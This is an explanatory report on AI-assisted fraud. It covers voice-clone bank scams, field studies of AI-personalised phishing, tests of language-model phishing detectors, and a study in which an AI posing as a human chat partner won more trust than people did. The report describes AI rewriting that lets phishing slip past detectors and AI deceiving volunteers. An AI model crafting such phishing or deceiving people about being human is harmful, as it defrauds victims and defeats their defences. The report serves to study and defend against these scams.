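# When AI assistance makes an offence harder to resist or detect

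## Two ways AI can help an offender

Offenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to write deceptive messages, copy voices, forge identity documents and break into computer networks. Some of this help reduces attacker effort, meaning the time, money and skill an offender needs for each attempt. The same gang can then make more attempts, or a less skilled gang can attempt offences it could not have attempted before. AI can also worsen the defender's position, meaning the chances that someone refuses the attempt, notices it in time, traces it and makes good the loss. A defender is anyone who can do any of these things, such as the person who answers the phone, a bank, an online platform, a market supervisor, a company's security team or the police. The two effects call for different remedies, and some legislatures treat damage to the defender's position as a ground for heavier punishment.

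A fraud on Fideuram, an Italian private bank in the Intesa Sanpaolo group, had elements of both. In February 2026 its then chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (Il Post, 2026) retells *Corriere della Sera*'s reconstruction of the events. The message mentioned technical problems that kept Intesa from acting itself, and the sum, close to €100 million, was normal for that kind of deal. A man who sounded like the head of an international law firm's Italian office then called. The chairman knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. After receiving emails with the account details, he had the finance department send €95 million abroad, mostly to China and Hong Kong. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the callers had used AI to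 replicate the lawyer's voice (*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026).

The bank soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted other banks and authorities in several countries. A Chinese bank returned €40 million immediately, and more came back from Portugal. The bank has recovered over half the money. About €36 million passed through a network of accounts into cryptocurrency, and nobody has traced it.

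The voice clone (synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person) probably saved the gang some effort. Recordings of a prominent lawyer are easy to find in interviews and conference videos, and Il Post describes the cloning as not very difficult. Without it, the gang would have needed a gifted mimic. The clone also defeated a check that most people rely on without realising it, which is recognising an acquaintance's voice. But the WhatsApp message, the cover story and the emails required no AI, and the chairman might have gone along even with a lawyer he had never met. Neither account connects AI with the laundering, which put the €36 million out of reach.

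Uplift is the change in what an offender achieves with AI, compared with the same offender using other available means. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposal for assessing models that anyone can download, rates the added risk as minimal where a model merely repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere, and notes that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison. Organisations also define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses the term for bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another. For the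 study of crime, it makes more sense to compare what the same offender can do with different tools.

### Refusing, noticing, tracing, recovering

Even with a proper comparison, "what an offender achieves" covers several stages, and AI may matter a great deal at one stage and not at all at the next.

Resistance is the target's refusal to do what the offender wants, whether or not the target recognises an offence. A clerk who refuses a fraudulent payment because the form is incomplete has resisted it. Suspicion without refusal is not resistance. According to Il Post, a company employee in Hong Kong grew suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction in 2024. The employee then joined a video conference where an AI-generated likeness of the finance chief confirmed the request, and the company lost $25 million.

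Detection means that a person or system flags an act as a likely offence. Tracing means following money or messages back to the people behind them, and recovery means getting the money back. These later stages can succeed even when the target completely fails to resist. In 2025 fraudsters imitating an Italian minister's voice persuaded a businessman to send them nearly €1 million, and Reuters reports that the money was later recovered.

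An American case shows the difference between resistance and detection more clearly. In November 2026 the US Department of Justice, in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), announced charges against three men over an alleged fraud on companies around the world. No court has tried the case. Prosecutors say the fraud took more than $129 million. The men and their associates allegedly emailed an employee in the chief executive's name, imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face on a call, and then referred the employee to a fake outside lawyer. In October 2024 an employee of a New York investment firm was deceived this way and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million. The firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment, as Edelson reports in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (2026). A bank in Rhode Island lost $2,684,580,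 according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026).

Resistance failed at both firms, but only one lost the money. In *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (2026), a commentary on the indictment, Brinsa points out that the filing does not explain what made the New York back office step in. Someone there may have spotted an impostor, or the payment may have triggered a routine rule that would have caught any impostor, with or without AI.

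### From attempts to losses

A simple accounting formula keeps the stages apart:

> expected loss = attempts × share that reach a target × share of targets who comply × share not stopped or recovered in time × loss per success

Each share applies to what remains from the previous stage. The number of attempts depends on the attacker's effort. A gang with a fixed budget that halves its cost per attempt can make twice as many. The three shares depend on the defender's side. Mail filters and switchboards block some attempts, resistance determines how many targets comply, and detection, tracing and recovery determine how much of the money is permanently lost. Loss per success doesn't belong clearly to either side, because the offender decides how much to ask for but a more convincing story will support a bigger request.

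In an invented example, an offender makes 10,000 attempts, and 50% of them reach a target. Of those 5,000 targets, 4% comply, or 200 people. The bank stops or recovers half of their payments, so 100 payments of 1,000 each succeed. The expected loss is 100,000.

Now suppose AI halves the cost of an attempt and changes nothing else. The offender makes 20,000 attempts and the loss doubles to 200,000. Each recipient is still just as likely to refuse, and the bank is still just as good at stopping payments.

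Suppose instead that the offender still makes 10,000 attempts, but AI makes each one more convincing and harder to stop. Compliance among people who receive the message rises from 4% to 10%, and the share of payments not stopped or recovered rises from 50% to 70%. Then 500 people comply, 350 payments get through, and the loss is 350,000. In this case the defender's position has worsened, because each recipient is two and a half times as likely to comply and the bank stops or recovers 30% of payments instead of 50%.

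If both changes happen at once, the loss is 700,000, because the factors multiply. A national fraud statistic alone does not show how much each change contributed. Losses seven times as high could equally come from seven times as many attempts, all as clumsy as the old ones.

Real cases rarely come with all five numbers. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that the group in the American indictment targeted thousands of companies in little more than a year and a half. This is weak evidence that AI reduced the effort involved, because bulk email took little effort long before language models, and one of the defendants allegedly played British lawyers himself, working from a handwritten script. For Fideuram, the only share anyone can estimate is that of the money still missing, €36 million out of €95 million, or about 38%.

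The formula also leaves out whether the offender is caught, as opposed to whether the money is stopped. Police in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the three men between June and September 2026, months after the alleged scheme ended in February and too late to block any of the payments. Any benefit from the arrests will come from fewer later attempts, so an AI tool that helped offenders hide their identities could raise losses for years without affecting the current fraud.

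### Detection rates and false alarms

The share of payments that a bank stops depends on how well it can tell fraud from honest business, and measuring that takes more than one number. The detection rate is the share of real offences that a person or system flags. The false alarm rate is the share of honest messages, calls, customers or trades that the same person or system flags. The base rate is the share of examined cases that are real offences.

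The table works through a bank that screens 100,000 payments. The figures are again invented.

| Screening | Base rate | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Share of alerts that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: detection 90%, false alarms 5% | 1% | 900 of 1,000 | 4,950 of 99,000 | 15% |
| Suspicious: detection 99%, false alarms 50% | 1% | 990 of 1,000 | 49,500 of 99,000 | 2% |
| Careful, with fraud ten times rarer | 0.1% | 90 of 100 | 4,995 of 99,900 | 2% |

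Because honest customers far outnumber fraudsters, more than four in five alerts from careful screening are false, even though the screening looks excellent on paper. If fraud is ten times rarer, the same screening produces 98 false alerts in every 100. A detector's score in a trial where half the samples are fake is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness in a bank.

The suspicious bank catches 99% of frauds and the careful one 90%, but to catch 90 more frauds the suspicious bank holds up 44,550 more honest payments, or 495 for each extra fraud caught. Dividing a bank's detection rate by its false alarm rate gives the factor by which an alert multiplies the odds of fraud. That factor is 18 for the careful bank and about 2 for the suspicious one. A bank that flagged every payment would catch every fraud, but the factor would be 1 and its alerts would carry no information. Similarly, someone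 who hangs up on every caller is safe from voice clones but also misses genuine calls from her lawyer.

More suspicion may still be the right choice if fraud would be ruinous and delaying a payment does little harm. But the defender is then accepting more false alarms for the sake of safety, and is no better at telling fraud from honest business. That ability improves when the defender catches more offences at the same false alarm rate, or as many with fewer false alarms. AI weakens it by making offences look more like ordinary business, so that the defender must accept more false alarms to catch the same share.

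### More alerts than anyone can check

An increase in attempts can lower the detection rate even when no single attempt is better made. In the earlier example, the careful bank's software raised 5,850 alerts (900 frauds and 4,950 honest payments). If its staff can check only that many, they can check every alert. Now frauds double to 2,000, each as crude as before, while honest payments stay at 99,000. The software still flags 90% of the frauds, so it raises 1,800 alerts for fraud and 4,950 for honest payments, or 6,750 in all. The staff can check only 87% of these. If they check them in no particular order, they catch 1,560 of the 2,000 frauds, which is 78%, down from 90% before.

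The detection rate has fallen from 90% to 78%, and the number of frauds missed has gone from 100 to 440. Attempts doubled and misses more than quadrupled. With ten times the original number of frauds the staff can check only 42% of the alerts, the detection rate drops to 38%, and 6,226 frauds get past them. The rule, once alerts outnumber what the staff can handle, is:

> overall detection rate = software's detection rate × alerts checked ÷ alerts raised

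So the factors in the loss formula are not independent. If doubling the attempts also raised the share not stopped from 50% to 60%, the earlier loss of 100,000 would become 240,000 instead of 200,000. Overload is hard to classify and easy to overlook because its cause lies in the offender's costs while part of the damage falls on the defender. An experiment comparing one AI-written message with one human-written message would show no difference between them and so miss the effect.

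A bank can check the largest or most doubtful payments first, hire more staff or automate the easy cases. These measures take time, though, and an offender can add attempts overnight. The arithmetic is much clearer than how often overload happens in practice. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of the benefits and risks of downloadable models, raises the possibility that AI-generated child sexual abuse material may overwhelm police resources. This is a warning about capacity and does not show how many cases the police have missed.

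### Defenders use AI too

The examples so far hold the defender's tools fixed while the offender's improve. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out a way of analysing misuse that avoids this. The analyst identifies the threat, how much of it already exists and the current defences, then assesses what the new technology adds, considers how defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Email filters, for instance, can catch phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) whether a person or a machine wrote it, and where they do, better prose does not help the offender at that stage. Defenders can also use the same models as attackers, for example to find flaws in software before someone exploits them. Of seven earlier misuse studies checked against these steps, six were incomplete. Their conclusions may still be right, but those studies on their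 own do not show that risk has increased.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) takes a similar approach to computer attacks. It splits an attack into seven steps, assesses how AI affects each step and the defences, and compares how much each side benefits. If AI improves an offence more than the defence against it, the result is a defender asymmetry, and the defender's position worsens. A more capable offender does not create this asymmetry if the defence improves just as much.

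The invented figures can also illustrate this. If AI raises compliance from 4% to 10%, as before, and the bank's own AI tools cut from 50% to 20% the share of payments that are neither stopped nor recovered, the loss is still 100,000. But 500 people have done what the fraudster asked, up from 200, and the bank has had to stop or recover 400 payments instead of 100.

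## Personalised phishing: a field experiment with 7,741 university employees

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, and counted how many clicked on the link. About 4% of recipients clicked when the email was generic, and about 10% clicked when a language model (software that produces text) had written it for them personally. These results are close to the invented rise in compliance from 4% to 10%. Writing a phishing message for one particular recipient is called spear phishing. Criminals have done this for years, but each email used to take a person time to write.

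The team built the experiment into the university's regular phishing training. A week before the first phishing email, all staff received a briefing with training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious. The emails went out over two weeks, and anyone who clicked saw a page that explained the exercise.

The automated attack started with only an email address. A program searched the web for the address and downloaded the first five results. One language model picked out information about the address's owner, and another condensed it into a short profile. A third chose a plausible sender from a list of invented senders, such as a conference organiser or a training provider, and a specially trained version of the same model wrote the email. Nobody edited the emails, but the researchers read each one before sending it and removed four.

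### Who received which email

The search found public information on 4,010 employees and nothing on the other 3,731, so the second group could only receive generic emails. The researchers split that group at random between a generic email written by a person and one written by an AI. From the 4,010, they randomly selected 100 people for personalised emails written by a human expert and 600 for the two generic emails. The remaining 3,310 received personalised emails written by the AI.

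The human expert, a senior researcher who knew phishing well, had five minutes to research each target on five websites and two minutes to write, and used the same invented senders as the AI. The generic email written by a human was a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service, adapted from earlier training. The generic email written by AI invited staff to a survey about internal communication. The team picked it from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

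| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personal | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human, personal | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI, generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human, generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the AI's personalised emails, based on 330 clicks from 3,310 emails sent. They calculated their other three rates from emails delivered, which would make this one 10.4%.

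The human expert got more than twice as many clicks per email as the AI. Only 99 of the expert's emails were delivered, so the expert's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's result. AI prose did not help by itself either. The gap between 3.7% and 4.1% is small enough to be chance, although this comparison rests on two emails about different subjects, and another draft might have done better or worse.

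### Comparing people who could have received either email

According to the paper's abstract, personalisation almost tripled the click rate. The text gives a factor of 2.74, which pools the AI's personalised emails with the human expert's. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* (2026), a summary from the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives 2.4, the ratio of 10.0% to 4.1%.

Both factors share a more serious problem. Everyone who received a personal email had some public presence, while most recipients of generic emails had none. People without a public trace may read their university mail less often, and fewer of the emails to them arrived at all. The 600 people with public information who received generic emails make a fairer comparison group. The appendix to the paper breaks the results down by the length of the profile that the AI had written about each person:

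| Profile | AI, personal | Generic, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| All with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |
| No public information | none sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |

Among people with public information, AI personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a factor of about 1.8. The comparison group produced only 32 clicks, so the true factor could be anywhere from roughly 1.2 to 2.5, which is still a real effect but well below a tripling.

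Some of the difference may also come from the subject of the emails. The AI mostly wrote about conferences, collaborations and seminars, while the generic emails were about a password and a staff survey. Employees had already seen password-reset lures in two exercises in 2024, which had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. The experiment had no group that received a conference invitation without personal details, so it can't separate the appeal of the subject from the appeal of the details.

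### Why longer profiles brought fewer clicks

In Braunschweig, the AI's personalised emails were less effective against people with long profiles, though one would expect more information about a target to help an attacker. These people clicked on 6.3% of the emails, about half the rate of everyone else, and hardly more often than similar people clicked on generic ones.

People with a large public presence may simply be more careful, although people with long and short profiles clicked on the generic emails at the same rate of 5.5%. With only ten clicks in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

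Czybik and colleagues attribute the halved click rate in the long-profile group to the content of the emails. They say the model repeated the facts when it had only a few, which kept the emails short and concrete, but paraphrased and strayed from them when it had many. In the long-profile group, 70% of emails had little or no overlap with the profile's most frequent words, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. The typical email in that group reused 17% of the profile's words, compared with 18% in the other groups. These are small differences to explain a halving of the click rate. The share of reused words would fall with a longer profile anyway, because space in an email is limited.

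Wrong details may have mattered more. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails they knew to be simulated phishing. GPT-4o had written the emails from information the workers supplied. Workers said they would open the link in 32% of cases when the model had information only about their workplace, and in 43% when it also had their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. More detail made the emails more persuasive overall, but a detail that didn't fit could make a worker suspicious. One participant distrusted a message about lesson plans because their job involved none.

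In Braunschweig the details came from web searches, and the model sometimes mixed up details of people with similar names. Longer profiles are more likely to contain such mistakes. This would explain the result, but Czybik and colleagues do not report how accurate the profiles were at each length.

In the American survey, the share of workers who would report the email also changed with the level of detail. Among those who would not open the link, it fell from 37% to 28% as the detail increased, while the share who would just delete the email rose from 14% to 20%. Someone who deletes a phishing email has resisted it, but the security team does not find out about it and cannot warn other recipients. These are questionnaire answers, so they show what people expect to do rather than what they do at work.

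### How the setting affected the click rates

Czybik and colleagues regard their 10% figure as a lower bound. The staff had regular training and a recent warning, and an earlier study by other researchers found more clicks when recipients got no warning. The team ran small language models on its own hardware, as a criminal might to avoid leaving records with an AI company. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

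This argument holds up well for the click rate but less well for the advantage of personalisation. A warning about phishing is more likely to make people think of password-reset emails than of conference invitations. If it put people off the generic emails more than the personalised ones, the experiment overstated how much personalisation helps on an ordinary day. An AI could also exceed the human expert's 24.2%, which the researchers treat as an upper bound for better models, because that figure came from only seven minutes of one person's work.

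Academics are also easy to target because universities publish staff pages and invitations from strangers at other institutions are a normal part of the job. The search still found nothing on 48% of the staff, so low-effort personalisation was possible for about half of them. That share may be much lower in a company that does not list its employees online.

The experiment reveals little about spam filters, because the university configured its filter to let the emails through. Czybik and colleagues report that the university's filter and threat-management system flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attacks. They give no separate rates for AI and human emails, so the figure shows that the filter was weak, but not that AI made the emails harder to detect. They also note that the reused sender names would have exposed the campaign to anyone who knew to look for them.

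Finally, the link led to a training page, where nobody could lose a password or money. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks.

### A smaller experiment in which AI matched the experts

A better-known study found no gap between AI and human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 volunteers, mostly around universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The click rate was 12% for an adapted spam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes corrected.

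The percentages correspond to 3 of 26 people, 13 of 24, 14 of 26 and 14 of 25. The difference between the spam email and the rest is far too large to be chance, but the groups were too small to rule out the AI being considerably better or worse than the experts.

The human emails were also very different from those in Braunschweig, where the expert wrote a new email for each person. Heiding and colleagues wrote a single invitation to a research project and sent it to the whole group with each recipient's name inserted, while their AI wrote about each person's own projects and interests. The study therefore found that individual emails by an AI did as well as what was nearly a mass email by people.

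An error in 11 of the 24 human-written emails further complicates the comparison, because the link accidentally covered all the remaining text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. This difference could also be due to chance, but it makes the experts' 54% click rate an unreliable benchmark.

The AI also used larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and GPT-4o, and could keep searching until it had enough material. The volunteers had supplied their university and field in advance, which helped it find the right person, and 88% of the profiles were accurate and sufficient. In Braunschweig, small models read only five search results. A stronger AI and a weaker human comparison both narrow the gap, and it is not possible to tell from the two studies how much each contributed.

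A simpler explanation for the high click rates in all three well-written groups is that the volunteers were more or less expecting a message about their own field. They had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", and nobody had mentioned phishing.

Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) gives a 54% click rate for AI-enhanced phishing campaigns, 4.5 times that of traditional methods, and a possible 50-fold increase in profit. All three figures match the results of Heiding and colleagues. If they come from that study, the 54% represents 14 volunteers and does not measure how often criminals succeed. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) calls the difference in click rates a "450% increase", but 4.5 times as many clicks is a 350% increase.

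In another study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, 12 of whom clicked. No one received a human-written email for comparison, so the study shows that such emails can work on older people but not that AI made them more effective. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

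### Language models as phishing detectors

Heiding and colleagues also tested how well AI models detect phishing. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o 381 emails, 363 of them phishing, and asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 100, counting 50 or more as an alarm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails, including every AI-written one, and none of the 18 legitimate emails. Oddly, it did worst on ordinary phishing, where it missed about a fifth. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails overall, and 15% of the AI-written ones that the team had sent to its volunteers. A company's protection could therefore depend heavily on which model its email provider chose.

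Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. If 1% of incoming mail is phishing, the estimate Heiding and colleagues use, such a detector would raise about 15 false alarms for every phishing email it caught.

In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) found false alarms when they tested models on 170 legitimate emails. In English, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of the emails, GPT-4o 10.0% and xAI's Grok-3 24.1%. If 1% of all mail were phishing and the model caught all of it, even a 2.4% false alarm rate would make 70% of alerts false. Claude's false alarm rate rose to 24.1% when the researchers translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

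The team also tested whether attackers could use AI to get phishing emails past an AI detector. GPT-4o rewrote 189 phishing emails in polished business English without changing their content. Claude had recognised 99.5% of the originals but missed 12.7% of the rewritten versions. GPT-4o missed 4.2%. Grok-3 missed none, but it flags emails so readily that it also marks a quarter of legitimate ones as phishing. The test somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the team chose emails that all three models had originally caught, so the detection rates could hardly rise. Still, it is direct evidence that rewriting by an AI can lower a detection rate.

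In the experiment with 101 volunteers, the emails had to pass ordinary commercial spam filters. In trial runs, the filters blocked several old phishing texts but none of the AI's emails. The experts' email also got through, so novelty may have mattered more than AI authorship. Heiding and Lermen point out that a filter that looks for known malicious text has little to match when every email is unique, and an AI can produce thousands of unique emails. They add that a phishing email and an honest one can have identical wording, in which case nothing in the text distinguishes them.

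A defender has some information that an outside attacker usually lacks. The system in *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) gives a language model samples of the recipient's earlier legitimate mail and data on link reputation to reduce false alarms. Screening also costs little. Heiding and colleagues put the price at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails and estimate that this may already pay for itself, but their calculation omits the time people lose when the system holds back legitimate mail.

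### A different mix of attacks

The human expert in Braunschweig wrote better emails than the AI, so the danger is that AI lets attackers send personalised emails to many more people. The expert needed seven minutes per email, so writing to all 3,310 people in the AI group would have taken 386 hours, or almost ten working weeks.

Czybik and colleagues put the AI's cost at 3 cents per email. They spent $20 on web searches and estimate $100 for about 50 hours on a rented processor, a total of $120 for 4,010 emails. Their introduction instead gives a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, or 4.5 cents each, and they do not explain the difference. Neither figure includes the work of building the system, but in both cases an additional email costs less than five cents.

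An email is only worth sending if its expected return exceeds its cost. At $0.03 per email and a click rate of 10.4%, each click has to bring in 29 cents on average. Seven minutes of human work costs about $4 at the average American wage, so even with a click rate of 24.2%, each click would have to bring in almost $17. At the world average wage of $2.25 an hour, each click would have to bring in only about $1. Offenders who could find skilled writers at that wage could therefore afford personalised emails long before AI.

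The expense of hiring people to write personalised phishing emails used to protect ordinary people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper on the economics of online crime, argues that attacks requiring effort for each victim are profitable only against unusually valuable targets, so most people never encounter them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example that knowing the name of a user's dog may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Software that researches a person for three cents removes much of this protection.

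Suppose an offender has 12 hours to email the 3,310 people. Without AI, he can write 100 personal emails and send everyone else a generic one. At the rates measured in Braunschweig, he would get about 212 clicks, or 6.4%. With AI, he can send everyone a personal email and would get 344 clicks, or 10.4%. The AI emails are no better than what a person could have written, but the average employee is more likely to click because AI saves the offender enough time to personalise every email. For the 100 most valuable targets, though, handwritten emails would still work better, since switching to AI would reduce his success rate from 24% to 10%.

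The offender also has to build or obtain the software, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours of work worth $16,120. With their click rate of 54%, an offender in a low-wage country recovers this cost after 2,832 targets if 7.9% of clicks lead to money, and after 9,878 if 2.35% do. They borrowed these conversion rates from legitimate marketing because nobody has good figures for phishing. With Braunschweig's click rate in the same model, the numbers rise to about 15,700 and 66,000 targets. At the model's lowest conversion rate, 0.6%, the software never pays for itself. A single university would have too few targets to recover the cost, but a gang can use the same software against many organisations.

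It is uncertain whether criminals are already doing this on a large scale. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 industry report in which spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), language models classified 65.6% of 6,000 reported phishing emails as spear phishing, but only 8.6% of those counted as personalised. The two sources clearly use different definitions of spear phishing. Francia and colleagues conclude that industry data cannot show whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

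A 2025 study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks examined attackers' use of AI in malicious email. Its lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove typing and grammar mistakes and have not changed their strategies. If the Braunschweig result for generic emails holds elsewhere, better prose alone wins them few extra clicks. It may help more in getting emails past filters, as it did when GPT-4o rewrote phishing emails that Claude had previously caught.

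## Romance scams: a week of conversation with a person or an AI

In a romance scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone online and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Unlike a phishing email, which has to work in a single reading, the scam runs for weeks or months, so the target has many chances to grow suspicious and friends or a bank have many chances to step in. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked on these scams, then tested whether an AI could keep up a friendship for a week without the other person noticing that it was an AI.

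### Who does the work in a scam company

Between 2022 and 2025 the team interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors whom crime syndicates had forced to work in guarded compounds. The other 30 held higher positions, such as team leader, compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist.

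The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. In the line, they build trust through weeks of daily messages. In the sinker, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to invest. They show the victim false profits, then invent fees when the victim tries to withdraw money.

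According to Gressel and colleagues, 87% of the labour consists of routine conversation that a language model could take over. The figure comes from a single division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. The researchers worked out its structure from floor plans sketched by former workers and staffing data confirmed by its personnel department. They found that 87% of staff worked on the hook and line stages, while the remaining 13% handled the sinker stage, management, money laundering and technology. Other companies may divide the work differently, although 127 of the 145 insiders described similar handovers between stages. The percentage counts staff in these roles and does not measure how well a model would do their jobs.

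From late 2024 the interviewers also asked about AI. All 34 people they spoke to in that period reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. Fewer than 35% described trials of further automation, such as one worker running several AI-written chats at once. Nobody reported an AI handling the trust-building stage alone, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

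Most of this reduces the attacker's effort, but some of it also makes the scam harder for the target to notice. A worker who speaks no English can now write it fluently, so clumsy language is a less useful warning sign. Face-swapping software, which most of the 34 described as routine, lets a worker appear on a short video call as the invented person. A target who takes the sensible precaution of insisting on seeing a new friend's face can therefore be falsely reassured.

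Full automation could also make the offenders harder to trace. A compound with hundreds of workers is visible, police can raid it, and survivors can testify about it. A gang that needed only a few senior staff would leave fewer witnesses, though it would also have less reason to enslave people. But automation may make little difference to how many offenders are caught, since police already catch fewer than 0.05% of them, according to an estimate cited by Gressel and colleagues.

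### Seven days with two partners

For the conversation study, the team recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university community and connected networks. Four took part in a pilot, and 10 of the other 32 withdrew. That left 22 people, 14 women and 8 men, from 12 countries.

Each volunteer had two chat partners, a person and an AI running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers thought that both partners were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. They agreed to chat with each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. The rules allowed only text, with no calls, pictures or links.

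The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training. They and the AI followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' methods, but kept the conversations platonic. Software delayed the AI's replies and made them look casually typed. The ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

After the seven days, participants rated their agreement with statements about each partner on a five-point scale. The statements covered reliability, emotional trust, trust online and feelings of connection, and the average rating was the overall trust score. The AI scored higher than the person, with a p-value of 0.007. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 7 of 1,000 such studies.

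The result was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and less clear for connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability and online trust, but those differences could easily be due to chance. With five comparisons, a stricter threshold of 0.01 is reasonable, and only emotional trust and the overall score meet it.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. This request stood in for a scammer's request for an investment. The AI got 46% of participants to comply, and the human partners got 18%.

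### How far the 46% and 18% reach

With 22 participants, these percentages correspond to roughly ten and four people. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people complied with only one. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, then six people complied only with the AI and nobody complied only with the human. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven in about 3% of studies. The figure rises to 7% if only three of the four complied with both, and to 18% if none did. Without that breakdown, the compliance result is suggestive at best.

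The requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own cover story, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted.

The 46% figure can't be used to estimate how many people would lose money to an AI. Installing a free app is a far smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings. Participants had promised to keep talking for a week, whereas many real targets never answer the first message. The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so a university seemed to vouch for them. Gressel and colleagues argue that their sample favours the defender, because university people are probably more used to digital technology than typical targets. The partners' introduction as study staff favours the attacker, and it isn't clear which matters more.

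These features applied to both partners, so they distort the comparison less than they distort the two percentages. The choice of human partners is a bigger problem for the comparison. Real scammers have months of practice, and their bosses punish them for missing quotas. The university's staff had six hours of training and were chatting as part of their ordinary work. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. The study supports the claim that an AI can hold a friendly conversation for a week and win at least as much trust as briefly trained people. It does not show that an AI would do better than a professional scammer, or that its advantage would last for months.

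Some of the AI's advantage may come from how much attention it gave. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to it and the rest to the human partner. One called its company "almost addictive". A human partner has other things to do, and so does a scam worker with dozens of conversations open. A gang could hire more people to give every target more attention, but a model provides it at little extra cost. As with the personalised emails in Braunschweig, saving the attacker effort may also make the approach more persuasive.

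Attention is probably only part of the explanation. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments with 492 participants, using a text exchange designed to make strangers feel close quickly. People or a language model had written the replies in advance, so the AI could not gain an advantage by being available more often. In emotional exchanges, participants still felt closer to the AI than to the human partners, but only when they believed it was human. The experiments measured closeness and did not ask anyone to do anything risky, but they make the trust result from the much smaller WhatsApp study more believable.

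### Noticing the AI, and asking about it

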